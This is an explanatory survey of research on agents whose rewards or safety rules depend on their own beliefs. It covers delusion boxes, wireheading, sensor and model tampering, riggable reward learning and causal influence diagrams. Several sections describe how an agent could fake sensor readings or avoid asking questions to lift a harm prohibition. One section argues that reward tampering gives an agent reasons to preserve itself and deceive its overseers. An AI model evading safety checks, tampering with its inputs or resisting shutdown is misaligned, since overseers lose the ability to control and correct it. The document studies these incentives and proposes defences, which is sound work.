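# Agents whose goals or rules depend on their own beliefs, and when they gain by manipulating those beliefs

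## How an agent's goals or rules can depend on its own beliefs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Agents rarely see everything relevant to a choice, so they act on beliefs. In most models, beliefs matter only because they guide actions. For example, a courier who wants a parcel delivered needs true beliefs about the address and gains nothing from a false one, even if it is comforting.

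Other agents gain directly from their beliefs. Some receive a reward for what they observe or believe, whether or not it is true. Others work under a rule that forbids an action when they think harm is too likely. In both cases, a change of belief can benefit the agent even if nothing outside it improves. Computer scientists and economists have modeled when this gives an agent a reason to manipulate its own beliefs, and most of their models start from the same few concepts.

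### States, observations and the belief state

The usual starting point is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of repeated choice by an agent that cannot see its full situation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building where the corridors look much alike. A POMDP has a set of *states* (the ways the world might be) and a set of *actions*. For each state and action, it specifies a reward and the probability of every possible next state. After each action, the agent receives an *observation*, whose probability depends on the action and the new state. A *policy* assigns an action to every situation the agent might face.

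Since the robot cannot see which state it is in, it has to remember something of its past. A *belief state* is the agent's probability distribution over the possible states, given what it has done and observed. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has computed its belief state correctly, no further detail of its history would help it choose an action. The policy can therefore take the belief state as its only input.

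Their smallest example shows how the belief state changes. Four cells lie in a row, with the goal in cell 3, and the other three cells look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. At first the robot believes it is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It then tries to move east and does not see the goal.

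The update has two steps. The robot first works out where the move could have put it: cell 1 with probability 0.067, cell 2 with 0.3, the goal with 0.333, cell 4 with 0.3. It then strikes out the goal, which it would have seen, and divides the rest by 0.667, the probability of not seeing the goal, so that the numbers again sum to 1. The new belief state is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. In general, for an action a followed by an observation o,

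b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where b is the old belief state, b′ the new one, and the sum runs over the old states s. This is Bayes' rule, applied after each move.

POMDPs do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. The robot uses up time when it stops to ask the way, and it learns something when it walks into a dead end. An agent may therefore choose any action partly for its effect on the belief state.

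### What an objective can depend on

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the true state. Because the agent cannot see that state, it plans using the average reward across states, weighted by the probability its belief state gives each one. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, since the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and the average is the reward it can really expect. This argument is sound, but it depends on the model being correct, so it does not cover an agent that can alter its sensors or its model.

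A designer may instead tie the reward to observations, often because nothing else can be measured. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

An agent's reward may also depend on the belief state itself. Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010) introduced this variant in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* because the goal of some tasks is to reduce uncertainty, which no reward on states alone can express. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, explains that an ordinary expected reward is linear in the belief (a weighted average), whereas a reward in the extended model may be any function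 of the belief. One example in the paper rewards the agent by the distance between its belief and complete ignorance. With two possible states, a belief of 0.5 and 0.5 earns 0, a belief of 0.3 and 0.7 earns 0.4, and certainty earns 1, even if the agent is certain of a disaster. This reward suits an inspection robot, and with its sign reversed it suits a controller that must protect someone's privacy.

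The term *belief-dependent reward* covers any reward computed from the agent's observations or beliefs and not from the true state.

Some objectives depend on another person's beliefs. The host of a surprise party wants the guest not to expect it, and a defendant wants the jury to doubt the prosecution's case. Neither can change those beliefs directly, so each has to influence them through what the guest or jury sees and hears.

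### Rules that depend on a belief

A *belief-dependent prohibition* forbids an action whenever a specified belief, usually the agent's probability q that the action causes harm, exceeds a threshold τ. The agent's belief state determines q. For example, *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024), a planning method for safety-critical tasks, calculates q by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which the action would count as a failure.

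People often follow rules that depend on their own beliefs. A surgeon, for example, does not operate until sure which kidney is diseased. Engineers now build such rules into machines. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot that must make sure its owner does not leave home without what they need that day, so it should be confident about the keys and the umbrella before the owner goes. They note that rewarding the right outcome would not ensure this, because a robot trained on reward might never go and ask if other clues predict when the umbrella is needed. They therefore used a planner that tracks beliefs to generate examples, and trained a policy to imitate them. In a simulated search task with irreversible actions, this policy succeeded more than 90% of the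 time, against at most 5% for policies trained by reward alone.

Several proposals for AI safety put the threshold in a guardrail, a separate system that checks what an agent is about to do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm, and the guardrail can block the action if the estimate is too high. *CORA* (2026) applies the idea to software that operates a phone. Each proposed tap or swipe gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the software acts unaided only if the score is at or below a calibrated threshold. In these designs the relevant belief is the guardrail's, so the agent would have to influence another system's estimate to gain more freedom. An agent that applies the rule to itself, by contrast, uses the same belief to plan and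 to decide what it may do.

With a threshold, the designer can name a target level of safety without tuning penalties against rewards, which Moss and colleagues count as an advantage. A *belief-level limit* caps the probability of harm that the agent assigns when it acts. A *plan-level limit*, which *ConstrainedZero* uses, caps the total probability of harm over a whole plan, judged in advance. An agent that takes twenty actions, each with an independent 0.1 chance of harm, stays within a belief-level limit of 0.1 throughout, but the probability that it does harm at least once is 0.88. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore uses two numbers, one as a threshold for each output of a guarded predictor and another for the risk that remains over its whole deployment.

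### The job and the sensor

A small example lets us compare the models. An agent can run a job that is worth 0.1 to it but might destroy someone else's data, a harm of size 1. The agent assigns probability q to this harm, starting at q0 = 0.3 before it gathers any evidence. The rule permits the job only if q is at most τ = 0.1, so the agent may not run it at first.

The threshold is q = 0.1 because the expected harm equals the benefit there. The economist Matthew Rabin contrasted two agents who might face such a choice. A *preference agent* weighs expected harm against its own benefit, while a *rule agent* pursues its own benefit whenever q is at or below the threshold.

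Suppose the agent now has a sensor that reads "safe" or "danger" and is right 95% of the time, whether the job is harmless or harmful. It reads "safe" if the job is harmless and the sensor is right, with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, or if the job is harmful and the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The total probability of a "safe" reading is 0.68, so the probability that the job is harmful after such a reading is 0.015 / 0.68, or about 0.022. After a "danger" reading, it is 0.285 / 0.32, or about 0.891.

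| Reading | Probability | q afterwards | Job permitted? | Probability of this reading and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 0.68 | 0.022 | yes | 0.015 |
| "danger" | 0.32 | 0.891 | no | 0 |

An agent that reads the sensor honestly therefore runs the job 68% of the time and causes harm 1.5% of the time. *CORA* calls the second figure executed-harm risk, the probability that an action is harmful and the threshold lets it through. Without the rule, an agent indifferent to the harm would run the job every time and destroy the data 30% of the time. Together, the rule and the sensor prevent 95% of the harm and reduce the agent's expected benefit from 0.1 to 0.068.

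### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the agent looks at the sensor, it can forecast what it will come to believe: 0.022 with probability 0.68 and 0.891 with probability 0.32. The weighted average is 0.015 + 0.285 = 0.3, exactly where it began. This holds for every Bayesian agent and every observation. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E).

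LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes that this is called the law of total expectation, or of iterated expectations, in probability textbooks. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it *conservation of expected evidence* in an essay of the same title. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they treated calm as proof too. Fear and calm cannot both be evidence of guilt, because if one raises the probability, the other must lower it. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan can lead an agent to expect, on average, to become more confident in a fixed proposition than it already is.

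An honest Bayesian can still usefully steer its own beliefs, because the law fixes only the average of its later beliefs and many objectives depend on their spread. Reading the sensor raises Molloy's reward for certainty from 0.4 to 0.9 on average, although the average belief does not change. The effect is starker with the prohibition. At q = 0.3 the agent may not run the job, but after the reading it may run it 68% of the time, with the same average belief. The rule depends only on whether q is at or below 0.1, so a belief of 0.891 restrains the agent no more than a belief of 0.11 would.

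### Three ways to lower the harm probability

The agent can lower q by changing the world, which is what the rule's designer would hope for. If it first copies the data to a safe place, the job can no longer destroy anything, and q falls because the danger has fallen. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a fixed proposition and the agent has changed the facts.

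The agent can also choose which evidence to gather: which sensor to read, whom to ask, and when to stop looking. If its only sensor were right 60% of the time, a "safe" reading would lower q to 0.12 / 0.54, about 0.22, and the rule would still forbid the job. The agent would therefore never run the job with that sensor, although it usually does with the 95% sensor. Its average belief after a reading is 0.3 with either sensor, and it violates no law of probability by preferring one to the other.

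Finally, the agent can corrupt the process that turns facts into beliefs. *Observation tampering* changes how observations relate to the state of the world, as when someone tapes a picture over a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues call it RF-input tampering, because the observations are the input to a reward function. In the extreme case, the agent has a *delusion box*, which lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. *Model tampering* instead changes the predictive model that turns observations into beliefs.

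Whether tampering with the sensor works depends on what the agent's model includes. Suppose the agent jams the sensor so that it always reads "safe". If its model includes the jamming, the reading carries no information, q stays at 0.3, and the rule still forbids the job. If the agent still treats the sensor as 95% reliable, q drops to 0.022 every time. The agent then always runs the job and destroys the data 30% of the time, although each run appears to satisfy the rule by a wide margin. An agent could also tamper with its model more crudely, by resetting its starting probability from 0.3 to 0.1, and would then need no sensor. In both cases, the agent could have predicted before it interfered that its later belief would be lower whatever the facts. An agent that keeps an accurate model and updates on it cannot predict such a fall, because of conservation of expected evidence.

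Everitt and colleagues call an effect an *instrumental goal* if the agent can cause it and it in turn raises the agent's reward. Under the prohibition, a lower q can be an instrumental goal because it can allow the agent to run a job worth 0.1. The backup qualifies by removing the danger. If the job stays just as dangerous, how could the agent run it more than 68% of the time?

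## Universal agents that can alter their own inputs

The agent could run the job more often if it could rewrite the sensor's readings. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this power to four theoretical agents with different objectives and argued that three of them would use it. Later authors looked for objectives, or limits on the agent's choices, that would remove the incentive to alter inputs.

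### Agents that value only their history

The four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a *universal* agent, meaning one that can learn to act in any environment a computer program could generate. It starts without knowing its environment and treats every program that might be producing its observations as a hypothesis. Each program q has a prior probability ρ(q). In AIXI, a program of |q| bits has a prior weight of 2^(−|q|), so shorter programs start out more probable. After each observation, the agent discards the programs that would have produced a different one. No computer could carry out this procedure in full. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an uncomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of computable agents.

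A history h lists all the agent's actions and observations so far. A utility function u assigns a number to each history, and a horizon function w sets how much utility at each later time matters to the agent at time t. The value of a history is

v_t(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max over a of v_t(ha),

where |h| is the length of the history and ha is the history followed by action a. In words, it is the weighted utility of the present step plus the value of the best next action. The value of an action is an average over the observations that might follow it:

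v_t(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v_t(hao), summed over the observations o.

The agent always takes the action with the highest value. These equations don't include the true state of the world, so an agent that controls its observations can control its utility. The equations leave the choice of u open, but no one seems to have rigorously treated a general class of utility functions for such agents until *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

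The four agents differ only in u and w:

| Agent | Utility | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | the next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and 0 otherwise | all, but each counts half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of an observation, 0 for a wrong one | the next m steps, equally |
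| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), the history's prior probability with its sign reversed | only the step m steps ahead |

A history has a low prior probability if few programs could have produced it, so the knowledge-seeking agent tries to make observations that rule out as many programs as possible. This means seeking observations it cannot predict.

Ring and Orseau then split the environment into an *inner environment*, which contains the world in which the agent has its task, and a delusion box, which stands between that world and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program d for the box. When the inner environment outputs the observation o′, the agent receives d(o′). At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, and it has to discover the box by exploring. P(DB) is the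 probability it assigns to the box's existence, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as they need.

### Which agents use the box

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. This earns the maximum reward if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of trying is therefore at least P(DB) per step, where P(DB) is the probability that the box exists.

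Suppose the agent leaves the box alone instead. Let r̄ be the average reward it would then expect in a world with a box. In a world without one, it can earn at most 1. Its value is at most P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB), so using the box is better once

P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB).

Moving the P(DB) terms to the left gives P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time P(DB) passes 0.67. The threshold rises to 0.91 if honest work earns 0.9, because the agent has less to gain. These thresholds are upper limits, since the derivation assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum reward. If the agent loses no reward when an attempt fails, it gains by trying whenever P(DB) is above zero.

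The goal-seeking agent uses the box because faking success can be quicker than achieving it. If the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has length k, and achieving the goal without the box takes l steps, the agent uses the box by the time P(DB) exceeds 2^(k − l). For a goal that takes 10 steps to achieve and 3 to fake, the threshold is 2^(−7), or less than 1%.

The prediction-seeking agent does best when its inputs are easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, by weight, so learning an environment with prior probability ρ(q) takes about −log ρ(q) errors. Many environments contain a delusion box, and together they are more probable than the true one. The agent therefore becomes confident that there is a box before it has learned how the rest of the world works. If the true environment had a prior probability of 2^(−100)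 and all environments with boxes together had 2^(−10), the agent would need about 10 errors to find the box and about 100 to learn the world. Once it finds the box, it programs the box to output something predictable and stops learning.

These three agents lose different amounts of information. The reward-seeking agent needs to replace only its reward and can leave its other inputs unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and perceive the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they lose their information about the world.

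The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It wrote the program in the box, so it learns nothing from the output except that a box exists. It can learn more from the inner environment, and Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers only a fully informed version of the agent, which predicts its observations using the true environment but still measures its utility by ρ. They expect the learning version to behave the same way because they expect learning agents to converge on their informed counterparts.

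They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The result for the reward-seeking agent is still hard to dispute, because it requires little more than the two inequalities above. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is less secure, and that agent's objective is of limited use. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the result may depend on the box being unable to generate random observations. He adds that people want agents for many purposes besides collecting knowledge, and that a knowledge-seeking agent could still take harmful actions to collect it.

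Researchers often call the behavior of the other three agents *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centers of their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the box a precise analogy for the reward-seeking agent. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) looks for similar behavior in models that grade their own work.

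### When deception leads to self-preservation

An agent that has secured the maximum reward can still lose it if something changes the agent. Ring and Orseau therefore consider a second model, in which the agent's program is part of the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 as long as its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue in Statement 6 that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

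The argument relies on special assumptions. The program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the reward to 0. The agent can fake its reward without losing information, because the rest of the observation can still contain the true reward. Both agents also already know their environment. Under these assumptions, a reward-seeking agent uses the box to receive a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact, and receives 0 once it is altered. The two agents therefore have the same utility function.

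Ring and Orseau believe that the result holds more widely. But the exact equivalence depends on the simpleton. If the environment could replace the agent with a different program that also set its reward to 1, the survival agent would have a reason to resist and the reward-seeking agent would not. The more robust conclusion is that an agent with a source of maximum reward has a reason to protect whatever keeps that source running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contains a similar argument about trained systems. People might switch off an agent they catch tampering with its reward, so an agent that sees a chance to tamper later already has a reason to preserve itself and deceive them. Until then, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion.

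For the other agents, deluding themselves conflicts with surviving. A goal-seeking or prediction-seeking agent cannot see threats while the box replaces its observations, so it might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive to learn, but survival alone is not enough to achieve its goal.

### Hibbard's reply: utility from a model of the world

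Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, accepts these arguments for agents whose utility depends only on observations, and proposes a different kind of utility function. The agent first infers a model of its environment, by choosing the program q that maximizes P(h | q) · ρ(q). It then calculates utility from the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of those states. In the terms used earlier, this is a reward on states, averaged over a belief state that the agent computes with a model it has learned. Hibbard illustrates the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about the dogs and not about the sight of them, he would avoid a delusion that kept him from knowing how they are.

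His first example is a world with three on-off variables, which usually repeat a cycle of seven configurations. At each step there is a 1% chance that one variable takes the wrong value and disturbs the cycle. The agent sees two of the variables and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a simple delusion box, which lets it overwrite both observations with values of its choice. During a training period, it learns how the variables interact and what overwriting does.

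Such an agent earns more when it estimates the hidden variable more accurately. Under its model, an overwritten observation carries no information about the world because it only repeats the agent's own choice. If the agent used the box, it would soon lose track of the cycle, so it leaves the box alone.

In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. By watching it, the agent can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the fourth, for an average utility of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

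Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid delusion. Both examples also depend on randomness in the environment. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything and would lose nothing if it stopped observing the world. A more practical difficulty is that the designer must describe what matters, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model. The agent must then find something in the model that fits the description, and the method fails if nothing fits or the wrong thing does. The model must also be accurate, though Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

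A utility function on states does not prevent delusion if the state includes the agent's sensor. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) construct a utility function that assigns each state the reward the sensor would report in it. An agent with this function would still jam its sensor. To prevent this, the function has to depend only on the world outside the sensor. Even then, an agent that serves people's wishes might change what those people want, so Hibbard suggests judging outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another.

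### A filter for agents that learn their objective

Designers often cannot write down what they want, so the agent has to learn its objective from rewards, answers or demonstrations. It can then also gain from false evidence by steering itself toward an objective that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter model this with a single action and a single reward. The action leads to a state s. A principal, the person the agent is meant to serve, looks at s and issues an inner reward u(s), where u is the principal's utility function. The agent receives d_s(u(s)), where d_s is the *self-delusion function*, which represents the condition of the agent's sensor. A working sensor passes the inner reward on unchanged, while one jammed at 1 always reports 1. The agent assigns a probability C(u) to each possible utility function and updates these probabilities as if the reward it received were the inner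 reward.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that is unsure whether it should win or lose:

| Possible objective | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid losing | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

An unrestricted agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor so that it reads 1. Only the second objective gives a lost position a value of 1, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose and assigns itself a utility of 1. A neutral position would have given it 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that learning the objective in this way gives no protection. After receiving a reward r, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign r to the state, so its expected utility always equals that reward and it behaves just like a reward-seeking agent.

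Their solution compares two forecasts. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the principal's true utility function gives s the value r. The forecasts should agree if the sensor is accurate. An action is *consistency preserving* if they agree for every reward in every state the action might lead to. The agent may choose only such actions. In the chess example, the agent is certain that the jammed sensor will report 1, but it assigns only a 1/3 probability to a lost position having a true utility of 1. The rule therefore excludes actions that might lead to a lost position with a jammed sensor.

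The proof that this removes the incentive takes one line. The agent's average later belief in a utility function u is

Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), summed over the rewards r.

If B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel, and the sum is C(u), the agent's initial belief. This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to the agent's objective. The agent can still learn from the reward what the principal wants, but it cannot choose an action because of what it will learn. Losing the game now has value 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

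The filter is close to a belief-dependent prohibition, but it compares the gap between two forecasts with zero instead of comparing the probability of harm with τ. Its practical advantage is that the designer does not need to list the actions that count as tampering or find the part of the agent's model that represents the sensor. The method still requires a distribution over utility functions that matches the agent's forecasts whenever the sensor is working correctly. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving this distribution from a few situations in which the sensor is known to work.

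An experiment tested this in a small simulated world with five ordinary states and four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward, and stuck at the highest. The reward-seeking agent always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reward. Two states with accurate sensors were enough for the filtered agent to recover the right distribution, and under most settings the filter left it only accurate states to choose from.

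The filter can allow harmless tampering. In the neutral chess position, it allows a sensor stuck at 0 because both forecasts are already 0, but the agent gains nothing from this. Everitt and Hutter leave more serious questions open, including whether approximate agreement between the forecasts is enough and whether the result extends to agents that act more than once.

### Rigging and influencing what the agent learns

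*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act many times while they learn what to want. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the agent's complete history. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor earns only 1 under the doctor reward function, so the child would do better to learn that it should be a banker.

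A process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent merely discovers them. For a reward function R, a history h and possible environments μ, this means

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the environments μ.

Whether the child's process is riggable or influenceable depends on what the child believes about its parents. If the child is certain that they will agree, their answer is a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it believes that each parent will independently say "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, both careers are equally likely whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. The process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice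 of parent determines its career, and there was no earlier fact to discover. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every objective it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 by both standards. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions would lead the best policy to make such a sacrifice. An agent with an unriggable process never makes this sacrifice.

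Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the link between the coin and the reward function without changing which side it will play. A win for white and a win for black each remain the objective with probability 1/2, so the average objective is unchanged. But the agent makes the reversal because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

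The two properties are partly equivalent. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward functions and leads to the same behavior, if the set of environments is large enough. The equivalence does not make the behavior any better, because the constructed process may attach strange reward functions to the facts. For the child with independent parents, two votes for "banker" would mean 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

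One suggested way to avoid manipulation is to make the agent's objective depend on a counterfactual. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if it were told instead to maximize the function someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of twelve squares. Money one step from the start earns a banker 10, and a stethoscope one step in the other direction earns a doctor 1. Each move costs 0.1, and the father is closer than the mother. If the standard agent asks nobody, it gives each career a probability of 1/2 of being right. The counterfactual agent pursues the career that the mother would name, which they treat as correct. The table gives the value of the best policy each agent learned.

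| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own measure | Its reward by the correct measure | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother before taking the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| independent answers | asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
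| the same answer, unknown in advance | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent wastes moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer makes "banker" its objective. In the second row, it avoids a question for the same reason. It knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, it can count the money as worth half of 10.

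The counterfactual approach takes away much of the designers' freedom to correct the agent later, which was one reason for letting it learn. Armstrong and colleagues warn that almost any process that people can modify while the agent runs will be riggable. To avoid this, designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence, including what "asking" and "parent" mean.

### The same agents under a prohibition

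None of the agents in these papers is bound by a rule about the probability of harm. The following is an inference from the papers' models, using the example of the job and the sensor.

Suppose first that the rule depends directly on an observation and permits the job whenever the reading that reaches the agent is "safe". The agent can program a delusion box to turn "danger" into "safe". It then runs the job every time and does as much harm as it would without the rule. Like the reward-seeking agent, it has to suppress only one signal and can keep all its other information. It may even keep a copy of the true reading, in which case it would know that the harm probability was 0.891 while the rule still permitted the job.

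A rule agent would run the job anyway. A preference agent has no use for the box, because it only wants to run the job when q is below 0.1, and an honest sensor reading already permits that. The rule agent earns 0.068 on average from honest readings and 0.1 from a working box. If a failed attempt to use the box would make it lose the job, it gains by trying when P(DB) exceeds 0.68. If a failed attempt has no penalty, it gains by trying whenever there is any chance of success.

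A rule that uses Hibbard's method would calculate q from a model that includes the box. Faked readings would then leave q unchanged, so the agent would have to read the sensor honestly to get permission. This protection is incomplete, because an agent under a prohibition gains from knowing more only if the rule currently forbids the job. In Hibbard's examples, the agent always gains from knowing more, because its utility depends on correct guesses. If q0 were 0.05, the rule would permit the job from the start, and a "danger" reading would raise q to 0.5 and make the rule forbid the job. The agent would then gain by using the box to block the sensor, even though its model was accurate.

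Everitt and Hutter's filter is harder to evade than a limit on q because their agent uses the same forecast, B, to apply the filter and to calculate what it would gain. If B wrongly predicted an honest reward from a jammed sensor, losing the chess game with the sensor jammed would pass the filter, but the agent would expect only −1/3 from it. By contrast, the job's benefit of 0.1 does not depend on q, so a mistaken fall in q lifts the prohibition without reducing the benefit.

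If the agent has to learn the rule, it may be able to steer what it learns. If it knows that only one of its two supervisors counts lost data as harm, it might ask the other one, or ask nobody. Suppose the learning process assigns probability 1/4 to the data mattering until the agent asks the owner. The harm probability q is then 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075, and the rule permits the job. If the owner says that the data matters, q rises to 0.3 and the rule forbids the job. With a riggable process, the agent can know that the owner would say this and still keep its permission by not asking, just as the standard agent in the grid took the money. An uninfluenceable process would take that knowledge into account, so q would be 0.3 immediately. But an agent that did not know the owner's answer would still prefer not to ask, because it is certain to be allowed to run the job if it doesn't ask and has a 1/4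 chance of losing permission if it does.

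## Causal diagrams of tampering with observations and with the world model

To find out whether an agent would use a delusion box, Ring and Orseau had to calculate what each course of action was worth to it. A *causal influence diagram* can save some of that work. It shows which variables can affect which, so a designer can check whether an agent could have any reason to influence a particular variable, even without knowing the exact probabilities or rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves what these diagrams can establish. Everitt and colleagues used them in their study of reward tampering, which also covers agents that fake their observations or change their predictive models.

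### How to read a diagram

A causal influence diagram has square *decision nodes* for the agent's actions, diamond-shaped *utility nodes* for what it tries to maximize, and round *chance nodes* for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. The agent chooses a policy that maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes, and each decision may depend only on the nodes with information links to it.

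Influencing a node X can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the agent either cannot affect X or gains nothing by affecting it. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the path posts → opinions → clicks meets this condition. The system might gain by stirring up strong emotions, for example, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

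The designers can remove this path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but the system would no longer gain from this. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on the same family of models and lists other uses for them, such as defining honesty, deception and manipulation in AI systems.

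Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals, because a path does not prove that an agent has the goal. An arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and a user's clicks might not depend on their opinions. No test based on the arrows alone could rule out more, because for every diagram with such a path, some choice of probabilities and rewards gives the agent the incentive. The proof covers a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The method also requires the designer to know the causal structure, and it does not measure how strong an incentive is.

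Showing that an incentive exists takes further assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supplies them for an agent that plans with belief states. The agent can rewire its reward, which fixes every later reward at the same value. The paper assumes that this value is high enough to beat any course of action without tampering, so the best policy tampers. Even a proven incentive is different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an incentive depends on whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over something, while an intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

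The path also shows why an agent might influence something. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that gets a user's step count from a fitness tracker and recommends how many calories to eat. The system would gain from making the user more active, because activity improves fitness whatever the system recommends. It would also gain from better tracker firmware, but only because a more accurate step count would improve its recommendation.

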